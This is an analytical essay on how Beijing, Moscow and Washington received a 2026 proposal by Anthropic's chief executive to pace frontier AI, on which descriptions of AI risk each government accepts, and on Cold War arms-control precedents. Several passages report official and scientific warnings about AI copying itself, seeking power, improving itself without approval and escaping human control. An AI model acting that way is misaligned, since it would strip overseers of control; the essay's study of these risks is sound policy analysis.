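Chinese distrust of Anthropic predates the September 2026 proposal. In September 2025 the company barred firms with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they were based. Two months later it reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, left for Google DeepMind that year and said that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision. More broadly, Liu Shaoshan, one of the researchers quoted by the Global Times, says that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe that AI will determine national security and the future of civilisation.

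American evidence partly supports Liu. Singer writes that the US government relies on companies such as Anthropic to adopt advanced AI, despite a bitter dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Some Americans also distrust the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. Cold War arms control offers no real precedent for this problem, because the companies that built American missiles did not propose the test ban.

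The timing can't have helped. Xi was due at the White House on 24 September, twelve days after the essay, and fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). If Beijing had publicly welcomed a slowdown, it would have made a concession before the talks began and received nothing in return. Any government might have held back for that reason. But the essay also came when American companies were ahead, and a Chinese strategist would notice the parallel with Washington and Moscow, which banned atmospheric tests after they had finished most of their own.

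The export controls have the most direct historical parallel. In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take charge of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. Washington would give up its bombs once the system was working. Moscow answered that the bombs should go first, and the plan failed. Amodei's plan raises the same question of who must act first, since China would have to slow down while the United States kept its chip controls in place. In its 2025 white paper, Beijing took the same position Moscow had, demanding that the largest arsenals shrink first.

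The phrase "Cold War playbook" probably refers to containment and rival blocs rather than arms control, since Chinese officials generally use "Cold War mentality" in that sense. China experienced containment itself. From 1950, the United States and its allies jointly embargoed strategic goods to communist countries, and for much of that decade the rules were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. A proposal that combines a slowdown with chip controls resembles both an arms control treaty and an embargo.

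A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that Amodei could not expect China to negotiate after he had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledges that the study did not test political leaders.

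Leaders seem less easily put off by harsh words. By Amodei's account, Bessent also thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, yet Chinese officials met him eight days after the essay to discuss an incident channel, and agreed to one at the summit. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty with it in 1987. Harsh words probably make it easier for Chinese newspapers to dismiss a proposal, but the proposal Bessent brought also differed in leaving out chip controls, which matters more.

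Doubt about the danger itself is the hardest reason to assess. "Fearmongering" suggests that Guo thought Amodei was exaggerating, and many influential Chinese do doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. The treaties of the 1960s offer little help in assessing this doubt, because everyone agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Public scorn is also a poor guide to what a government believes. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946 but had decided to build one by 1955.

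### Chinese experts who share the fear

Some well-known Chinese scientists had already endorsed a limit on something close to what worried Amodei most. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and several Chinese colleagues signed a statement with Western scientists. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Shultz complains that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. The Beijing statement supports Shultz, although it does not bind the companies that train Chinese models. In November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* also published an essay warning that frontier models showed signs of escaping human constraints.

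Many of these experts object that American companies keep their models closed. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who helped found the Tsinghua talks with Brookings, argued in Paris in February 2025 that open models are safer because anyone can look for faults in them. She also regretted that relations between China and the United States were getting worse just as the science was advancing. The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio objected that criminals can use open models too, but conceded that faults were easier to find in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

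This gives more weight to the third researcher in the Global Times article, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, which are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's business as well as American security, and an outsider can't easily tell which purpose comes first. But a company that cared only about its market share would have little reason to ask for limits on its own progress while it was ahead.

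### Amodei's defence and the December paper

Amodei (2026) answered some of his critics in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that he wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He offered Chinese critics no concession on the controls, but he welcomed the incident channel and proposed binding rules for his own industry, including audits, permanent evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

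The best argument for Amodei's good faith is that Anthropic acted before anyone else had promised anything. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he notes that a later White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry, so the Trump administration was not hostile to every part of the plan. A unilateral step can lead the other side to reciprocate, as George H. W. Bush's did in 1991. But Bush commanded the whole American arsenal, while Amodei controls one company, so a Chinese developer that copied him would have no assurance that OpenAI or Google would do the same.

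Another critic, the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he is frustrated that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

On 4 December Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a cap at that level, which is within the range campaigners have proposed, would not have stopped them. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so his paper does not undermine the case for export controls. But it suggests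 that inspectors who only counted chips would miss much of the progress they were supposed to slow.

Beijing and Moscow have not had time to give the paper a considered answer. The paper makes Amodei's third step harder, because someone has to test an unreleased model inside the company to measure what it can do. Anthropic chose its evaluators from an American organisation it already knew. DeepSeek would have to admit testers whom Washington trusted, and Anthropic, which won't even sell its models to Chinese firms, would have to admit testers whom Beijing trusted.

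## Which descriptions of AI risk are accepted in Beijing, Moscow and Washington

Two months after China's foreign ministry responded to Dario Amodei by complaining about "fearmongering", the party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival. So Beijing accepts some frightening descriptions of AI, and anyone who wants an agreement needs to know which descriptions each government will use.

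The table shows whether each government has used, ignored or attacked seven common descriptions of AI risk, as a simple test of whether it accepts them. "None known" marks a gap in the public record. Russia has the most gaps, because its officials say little about AI risk where foreigners can easily find it.

| Description | Beijing | Moscow | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new nuclear weapon | None known | Putin used it, February 2024 | Used it to promote building AI, November 2025 |
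| Guardrails between rivals | Attacked it, March 2023; redefined it, November 2024 | None known | Has used it since 2021, most recently in November 2026 |
| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | Used it, October 2023 | Welcomed the Chinese text, May 2024 | Used it, October 2023 and July 2025 |
| Loss of control | Used it, July 2023 and September 2024 | In a company code, October 2021; Putin, February 2024 | Used it, October 2023; revoked that text, January 2025 |
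| Human extinction | Used it, September 2025 and November 2026 | None known | The Pentagon rejected it, September 2026 |
| An emergency to prepare for | Used it, February and April 2025 | None known | Used it, July 2025 |
| A disease to contain | None known | None known | None known |

### AI as a new nuclear weapon

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) is the best-known version of the nuclear comparison. Henry Kissinger had helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty half a century earlier, and Graham Allison is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a standard book on the Cuban missile crisis. They recall that Washington and Moscow discovered shared interests even while racing each other. Both wanted to keep the bomb away from other countries and from terrorists. Each also benefited if the other guarded its weapons well, so they shared their methods for securing them. Kissinger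 and Allison thought that the United States and China briefly held a similar duopoly in AI.

But they thought AI differed from nuclear weapons. Companies lead its development, whereas governments built the bomb. Much of the progress happens in people's heads, so inspectors cannot count it as they count warheads. They also thought AI would not allow the decades that arms control took. They dismissed a pause, a ban and a world authority for AI as repeats of nuclear-era proposals that had failed because they required great powers to give up sovereignty. Their more modest advice was that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping should meet in private, compare their fears and their precautions at home, and appoint a group of scientists to advise them. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear material could come later.

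Biden and Xi met the following month and agreed to hold talks on AI, but officials had been planning that summit anyway. Xi had received Kissinger warmly in Beijing in July 2023, so Chinese officials were unlikely to attack the essay. None is known to have endorsed it.

Beijing has good reasons to avoid comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Chinese officials remember the early nuclear order as a monopoly that tried to keep China out. Kissinger and Allison, who called the Non-Proliferation Treaty perhaps the most consequential result of Cold War arms control, proposed including China among the leading powers this time. But China presents itself as a spokesman for developing countries, which would be excluded. India, for one, would not want an AI version of the treaty.

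The Trump administration uses the nuclear comparison for a different purpose. An order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in government science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That comparison is with the race to build a weapon first, and it doesn't address how to live with a rival who has one too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who reports that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe.

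Vladimir Putin has made an argument close to Kissinger's. In an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024, he said that nobody could stop research on AI, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder. He added that the nuclear powers had reached agreements once they felt that their weapons threatened everyone's existence, and that he expected countries to regulate AI once they felt a similar threat from its "unbridled and uncontrolled development". Like McGuire, he expects fear to come before agreement. But this was one remark in a two-hour interview, and Russian diplomats do not seem to have built a proposal on it.

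### Why Chinese officials distrusted "guardrails"

Biden asked for "guardrails" to keep competition from turning into conflict at his first video summit with Xi, in November 2021. Chinese officials took this as a request to put up with American pressure quietly. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, told reporters that the American call for guardrails meant China should not answer back when attacked. He said no number of guardrails would prevent a derailment if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path.

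Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat who had run East Asian policy at the State Department, explained the distrust more fully in an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, early in Biden's term. She argued that the Soviet agreements, which American officials were offering as a template, had depended on improving relations, roughly equal forces and a shared wish to spend less on arms. In her view, Beijing regards America's huge military budget as a strategic mistake and has little wish to help correct it. She also thinks that Beijing values uncertainty about how it would respond to American moves, above all over Taiwan, and fears that clearer rules would make Washington bolder.

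Her point about improving relations fits the 1972 agreements better than the hotline, which came only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The rest of her explanation has held up well.

Xi later used the word "guardrails" for demands on the United States, whereas Biden had meant procedures that both countries would follow. In Lima in November 2024, Xi told Biden that China had four red lines, concerning Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. According to the Chinese account, he called these the most important guardrails for the relationship.

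On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). "Guardrails" was Trump's word, and China's short record of the meeting gives only Xi's usual line about human control. But Beijing did not object to the word this time, as Qin had earlier. It may also accept guardrails more easily for a technology than for its own conduct, since Chinese engineers already use the literal translation, *hulan*, for the filters that stop a model from giving harmful answers.

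### Loss of control and the *Qiushi* essay

Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI for longer than many Americans assume. At the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned against letting AI become a runaway horse and said people must be able to press a pause button. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a guide for developers and regulators on AI risks. It lists the risk that a future AI could copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The second edition, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control a general principle and refers to risks that threaten human survival. The framework is not binding, and most of it deals with more ordinary problems, such as biased data and software flaws.

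In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. A Xinhua commentary the next day added that without reins it might become a wild horse beyond human control. The reins were Xinhua's addition, but its editors are careful about extending Xi's metaphors.

The November essay gave an existing idea more authority because it appeared in *Qiushi*, which the Party's Central Committee publishes and officials across the country read to learn the approved line. In the essay, *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that risks to human survival might even appear. "Qing Yuan" is probably a pen name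 for the journal's staff, so the essay is better evidence of what the journal will publish than of any one person's opinion.

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may see it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take Qing's key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely, since *baofa* can mean a burst or an outbreak. Chinese specialists usually translate "intelligence explosion" with *baozha* instead. The rest of Qing's sentence, about AI acquiring its own goals, makes the technical meaning more likely. But many Chinese researchers don't expect a sudden explosion. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, finds that they tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from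 the physical world.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph about forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing then gives a whole paragraph to inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Later he blames "individual countries" for repeated rounds of export controls.

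Qing's remedies are much milder than his warning. He wants better tools for detecting risks, warning systems, emergency response, red lines and help for poorer countries. He does not ask anyone to slow down, limit compute or admit inspectors. He proposes to start with subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and to build trust from there. That is a strange place to begin if AI might threaten human survival, but Qing may doubt that Washington would agree to anything harder yet and want to repair the relationship first, as Chinese negotiators usually do.

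On 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the part of the essay that contains the passage, leaving out the complaints about export controls and the list of remedies.

### One word for safety and security

Qing uses the word *anquan* six times in three consecutive sentences of the *Qiushi* essay. He wants countries to balance development and *anquan*, draw *anquan* red lines and strengthen the *anquan* baseline so that AI stays under human control. He then objects to countries that stretch the idea of national *anquan* and put their own *anquan* above that of others. An English translator would probably write "safety" for some of these and "security" for the rest, but in Chinese the passage reads as one argument for both preventing a runaway AI and lifting American export controls.

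A company pledge caused more confusion. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments, which the English version called commitments on "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, was less impressed and compared it with a standard that China's internet regulator issued in 2025, which ten of the seventeen companies had helped to write.

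The standard lists 31 risks, and the first group consists of violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. In a set of sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to produce, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. When Colville asked a model from Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, about the democratisation of Taiwan, the answer was that there was no such thing, which was safe by the regulator's criteria.

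Singer and Colville may both be right about what they examined. A company can test the same model to see whether it helps with biological weapons and whether it produces forbidden political content. But the regulator checks the political content before a model can go on sale in China, while the commitments on catastrophic risks are voluntary. At the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese developers had published a policy for catastrophic risks like those of the main American companies.

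The Russian word *bezopasnost* also means both "safety" and "security", so English is the only one of the three languages that separates them. Negotiators can avoid the ambiguity by describing events. "A model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control" is clumsier than "a safety incident", but unlike that phrase it means much the same thing in Chinese, Russian and English.

### Terrorists, emergencies and epidemics

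Misuse by terrorists and criminals is an easy subject to agree on, because no government defends either group and controls on them don't restrict its own forces. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on countries to work together to prevent such misuse. Biden's order on AI of the same month covered AI's help with biological and chemical weapons, and so did the Trump administration's plan of July 2025. However, governments might disagree if they had to name the people they meant. Colville found that in the Chinese sample questions, academic research or public art could count as "terrorism and extremism".

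The description of AI accidents as emergencies is almost as widely accepted. In February 2025 the Chinese leadership issued a new national emergency response plan that lists AI *anquan* incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In April Xi asked officials to set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and Qing repeats his request almost word for word. The American plan of July 2025 has a section on responding to AI incidents, and China and the United States agreed on an incident channel in September 2026.

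This language has an advantage over talk of superintelligence because officials who think AI will never escape human control can still prepare for it to fail. Qing gives the example of a flaw shared by widely used open models, which damaged companies in dozens of countries in 2026 and took longer to repair because national rules on reporting flaws conflicted. But the national plan shows only that Chinese officials expect AI incidents of some sort, which could mean a model attacking a power grid or one spreading rumours during a flood.

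The newest suggestion, from Yang (2026) in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, is to borrow from disease control. Yang argues that the hotline is the wrong template because AI spreads, whereas nuclear weapons belong to a few states that keep them in known places under a chain of command. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang also reports that the incident channel was at first little more than an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff.

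He is right that many AI dangers spread more like an infection than a missile, and a good warning system would help with a flaw in a popular open model. A disease-control approach is less useful against a deliberate attack by a government, which has no reason to report itself. Countries that report outbreaks can also be penalized for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A company or country that reported a dangerous AI might expect similar treatment.

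Treating AI like a virus would also be politically awkward, because an American negotiator who proposed it would remind his Chinese counterpart of the quarrel over the origin of Covid-19. The White House website still has a page blaming a Chinese laboratory for the disease. In May 2025 China voted for a new international agreement on pandemics, Russia abstained, and the United States, which was leaving the World Health Organization, took no part.

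### From "safety" to "super intelligence" in Washington

Official vocabulary has changed more in Washington than in Beijing or Moscow. The title of Biden's order included the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and the order addressed models that might evade human control. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later his vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a conference in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the title of the administration's July plan began with *Winning the Race*.

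On 29 September 2026 Trump dropped the term "artificial intelligence" as well. The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) made "super intelligence", or SI, the government's term. The order leaves the definitions in existing laws unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. It gave regulators 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On the day of the order, the big American developers signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House called the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, a title that leaves out the word "safety".

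The analyst in that headline, Jiang Yuhao, responded that the technology did not deserve the name. He argued in a Chinese policy journal that AI had done little for productivity outside the computer industry and that generative models could handle only explicit, repetitive tasks. His second claim fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026. But he identified a weakness of the new term. A government that calls every chatbot superintelligence encourages people to object that chatbots are not superintelligent, and it will lack a separate word for a superintelligent system.

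Much of the work on safety continues, though the vocabulary has changed. The renamed centre still tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and the July plan treats biological weapons as a serious risk. Extinction is less accepted as a risk. In September 2026 the Pentagon rejected a former Anthropic researcher's warning about it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Trump has been less consistent. In November he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", an ambiguous remark that seems to express some doubt.

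### Sovereignty in Moscow

Russian officials talk mostly about who owns AI. In November 2023 Putin called the dominance of foreign AI systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that Western models ignored Russian culture. Two years later he described reliance on foreign models as a question of state and technological sovereignty, and also of sovereignty over values, which was a newer theme for him.

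Moscow also resists rules from outside. At the Security Council's debate on AI in July 2023, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyanskiy said the Council was the wrong place to discuss it and that specialists needed to study it for years first. He also suggested that the danger came less from AI than from its unscrupulous promoters in advanced democracies. Russia's later votes against UN resolutions on military AI are consistent with this resistance.

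Russia has accepted more of China's description of AI risk than of the United States'. In a joint statement with Xi in May 2024, Putin opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold back other countries' AI. Russia also welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative in the statement, thereby indirectly endorsing its language on terrorists' use of AI and human control over it.

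One Russian text does address loss of control directly. It is a code of ethics for AI that large Russian technology companies signed, with official support, in October 2021. It has a short passage on self-improving systems, written five years before Amodei made that danger central to his argument. The code asks developers to work together to prevent possible threats from "strong" AI, and says that the state should control its use. Characteristically, this remedy would keep such a system under Russian control but would do nothing about American or Chinese ones.

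Russian officials are not publicly known to have responded to the Kissinger and Allison essay, to guardrails for AI or to the disease model. They may have views on all three, and may express them in Russian meetings without foreign participants.

### Evidence about the wording itself

Nearly all of this evidence consists of official reactions, which cannot show whether a government was responding to the wording of a description, the person who used it or the demand that came with it. No published experiment seems to have tested different descriptions of AI risk on officials in the three countries.

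The closest thing to a record of shared wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in England in October 2023. Their Beijing statement of March 2024, which opposes AI that improves itself without human approval, begins by recalling how scientists and governments cooperated during the Cold War to avoid nuclear disaster. Chinese scientists can therefore endorse a nuclear comparison even if their government avoids it. Participants in a Venice meeting that September called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies, and a Shanghai meeting in July 2025 focused on keeping advanced systems under human control.

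China's emergency plan came five months after the Venice statement, but ministries spend a long time drafting such plans, so the timing doesn't show that the scientists influenced it. The statements also contain only the wording that both sides accepted. The phrases that one side proposed and the other refused would be more useful, but nobody has published them. The participants had agreed to attend a meeting on AI safety, so they were already easier to persuade than most generals.

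Two Global Times articles suggest that Beijing objected more to Amodei's demand for export controls than to his warning about loss of control. On 10 September 2026 the newspaper reported, in an item that Cowhig has translated, that three Anthropic researchers feared an out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. It presented this as news from America, under a headline about a "doomsday warning". Three days later it attacked Amodei's essay, which gave much the same warning but added the demand for export controls. This is only one pair of articles, and a newspaper may treat a chief executive more harshly than his employees anyway.

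Chinese translations of American essays support the same conclusion. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that a financial news service translated almost all of an earlier essay by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but cut the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The service kept his general argument about authoritarian misuse of AI. Another translator replaced the Party with "large state entities". The cuts are probably self-censorship, so they show what editors think they can safely print rather than what readers would find convincing. Chinese readers can evidently get most of the American case for worrying about AI, except the parts about their own government.

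Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, most fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially does not want Anthropic to be one of them. He wrote this in a September blog post that many Chinese readers shared. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu takes very powerful AI seriously and expects it to match his own skill at writing code for AI chips within a year. A warning about concentrated power would probably persuade him more easily than one about extinction, but not if it came from a leading American AI company.

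## Culture or position: what explains the different readings

Liu Shengyu's distrust of Anthropic could have several sources. He may share a common Chinese view of how strong countries treat weaker ones. He also works for a company that is behind, and people in that position tend to dislike the leader's rules. Or he may be taking sides in a Chinese debate about open models. It is similarly unclear whether the national readings of Cold War arms control come from culture, position or domestic politics.

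If lasting culture explains the readings, they should persist when the balance of power changes. If relative strength explains them, whichever country is behind should distrust limits, and distrust them less as it catches up. This prediction depends on the type of limit, since a country that is behind has good reason to fear a freeze but much less reason to fear an equal ceiling. If domestic politics explains the readings, people in the same country should disagree, and policy should change when a different group takes power.

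### Gray, Johnston and the trouble with testing culture

Culture is the hardest explanation to test, because scholars disagree about what it includes. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China, argued in a 1995 article that researchers in the tradition Jack Snyder started had no convincing way to isolate the effects of culture. He wanted to limit the concept to ideas, such as beliefs about how common conflict is, whether one side's gain is always the other's loss, and how well force works. Researchers could then work out which options those beliefs favour and check whether leaders chose them.

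One of Johnston's main targets was the strategist Colin Gray. In *Strategic culture as context* (1999), Gray admitted that his early work may have looked "perilously tautological" but insisted that culture includes behaviour as well as ideas. Gray wrote that "Germans cannot help but be Germans", whether they are fighting the war they prefer or the one they must. He compared Johnston to a doctor who thinks people have entirely separable bodies and minds.

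Gray's definition makes the theory impossible to test because it counts conduct as part of culture. Suppose a scholar says that Russian culture is secretive. When Soviet negotiators refuse to supply missile numbers, the scholar can treat the refusal as confirmation. When Moscow later lets American inspectors live beside a missile factory, the scholar can say that the culture has evolved, or that the Russians are being open in a Russian way. No Soviet decision could have proved the scholar wrong, so an American negotiator in 1986 could not have used the theory to predict what Moscow would do.

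Johnston had tried his own method in a 1995 book on the Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644. Ming officials honoured a Confucian tradition that preferred virtue and diplomacy to force. But their advice followed a second tradition that treated conflict as constant, and they were more likely to favour attacking the Mongols when China was strong. This makes it hard to separate culture from strength, because followers of the second tradition learned to pay attention to relative strength. Johnston also suggested that many different societies may share such a culture, in which case it can't explain why Beijing, Moscow and Washington disagree.

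Despite their quarrel, Johnston thought he and Gray agreed on a great deal, as he wrote in his reply, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), including that strategic culture is more than a by-product of material power. He also found a weak point in Gray's argument, which Poore (2003) explains in *What is the context?*. Gray had written that Britain's maritime culture made its huge army in France during the First World War feel unnatural, but he did not explain why Britain sent it. If something other than culture explains that choice, culture can be separated from other causes, and researchers can compare their effects.

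Poore mostly sides with Gray, though he thinks Gray should be more consistent and treat even geography as something people understand through their culture. He also asks how Johnston would measure a culture or explain why one replaces another. These are good questions, but Poore himself gives up on prediction.

In a 2006 essay, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026), Gray called the definition of strategic culture "a burning issue for theory builders" but of no great significance otherwise. That may be true for a historian describing the Soviet army, but a negotiator has to separate beliefs from behaviour, as Johnston does, to know whether better terms would change the other side's answer.

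### China signs the comprehensive test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. It looked like a much worse deal for China than most of the agreements China had denounced. By Gallagher's count, China had conducted 46 tests by 1996, against 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia, and the treaty would prevent China from closing that gap. Chinese weapons designers wanted lighter warheads for mobile missiles, but a country with less test data finds it harder to change a design and trust the result.

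In January 1996 Johnston published an article in The China Journal on whether China's growing participation in arms control showed learning or adaptation. Learning would mean that officials had come to believe in cooperative security, and adaptation that they had changed tactics while still pursuing relative power. Gallagher reports that Johnston's evidence ran to the autumn of 1995. Johnston found that China now had a community of arms control specialists with links to the same foreign groups that had influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, which was some evidence of learning. But he expected officials to keep taking advantage of other countries' restraint. He predicted that China would cooperate enough to improve its image but would not commit to a ban in 1996 if that kept it from developing a more flexible deterrent.

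The prediction was reasonable. China tested two nuclear bombs in 1994 and two more in 1995 during the negotiations, and because the talks required consensus, it could have dragged them out. Instead, it made several large concessions in the final year. It stopped insisting that the nuclear powers also promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and it dropped its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions, such as those for digging canals. It also agreed to let governments use evidence from their own satellites and sensors to request inspections, although few countries had good ones.

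China insisted on safeguards against the abuse of inspections, and on the treaty taking effect only after every country able to test had joined, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. After a last test in July 1996, China announced a moratorium. On 24 September it became the second country to sign, after the United States, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Johnston's forecast was wrong, but China's signature doesn't prove that its officials had come to believe in arms control. The signature fits Gallagher's view that China cooperates when the other nuclear powers seem to be adopting Chinese ideas. She adds that Chinese officials thought their existing arsenal was good enough for deterrence. CISAC, whose account is very sympathetic to the Chinese delegation, says Beijing also wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth.

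Johnston (2007) moved closer to the learning explanation in *Social States*. He concluded that Chinese officials accepted more limits on their country because they spent more time with foreign counterparts in security institutions. He considered imitation and social pressure as well as persuasion. A diplomat who accepts limits to win his colleagues' approval has not necessarily changed his mind.

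The American record is just as hard to explain by strength. The United States had the most test data, so it should have welcomed a treaty that stopped other countries from gathering more. But in October 1999 the Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, with all but four Republicans against it. Opponents worried that small explosions could go undetected and that old warheads could not be kept reliable without tests. The argument continues, and The National Interest's *Nuclear Test Ban* advises Washington not to ratify the treaty while it cannot fully verify small violations, but also not to withdraw its signature. In Gallagher's view, the vote and the later US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty taught Beijing that American democracy makes the United States a less reliable partner.

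China has not ratified the treaty either, and says it will when the United States does. American officials have accused China of small secret tests, which it denies.

The treaty is the best example of China accepting a limit while far behind, yet Chinese specialists still cite it as a trap. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, writes that it locked China's programme in at a low technical level. This reading survived even though China's behaviour contradicted it. Gray's definition makes that contradiction hard to describe because it puts the reading and the behaviour in the same category.

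### Moscow opens its factories

Soviet diplomats themselves sometimes attributed their government's secrecy to culture. When Vladimir Semyonov handed over a table of Soviet forces during the SALT II talks, he told his American counterpart, Paul Warnke, that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military activities on its territory, and in July 1988 Americans began monitoring outside the missile factory at Votkinsk. Even a habit this old can change within ten years, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

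Relative strength doesn't explain the timing very well either, because the two nuclear arsenals were roughly equal throughout. Gray agrees and attributes the change in Soviet policy to a radical change in ideology, when American military power had changed much less. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same article, where he says that if strategic culture can change greatly from one decade to the next, "culture" is probably too pretentious a word for it.

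Domestic politics fits better, because the main change was that Gorbachev and his allies took power. But they wanted to save money because the economy was in trouble, and economic decline also weakens a country relative to its rivals. Those who still attribute Russian policy to a culture of secrecy can cite Vladimir Putin's refusal to resume inspections in 2022.

### The United States refuses limits in space

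Washington usually prefers binding limits and Beijing prefers declarations, but in space their preferences are nearly reversed. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty to ban weapons in orbit, and no American president of either party has accepted it.

American resistance was strongest under George W. Bush. Gallagher describes his policy as an ambitious attempt at unilateral dominance, in which the United States would use space to find and help destroy threats on earth while denying others the use of space against it. In 2005 the United States, which had previously abstained, began voting against the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Bush's 2006 space policy opposed any new legal restriction on American activities there.

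The United States had more to lose in space than any other country, and the draft treaty from China and Russia would have restricted American weapons more than Chinese or Russian ones. The draft would have banned weapons in orbit, including the interceptors that Americans have wanted since Ronald Reagan's presidency. It would not have banned building or testing ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, like the one China used to destroy one of its own satellites in January 2007.

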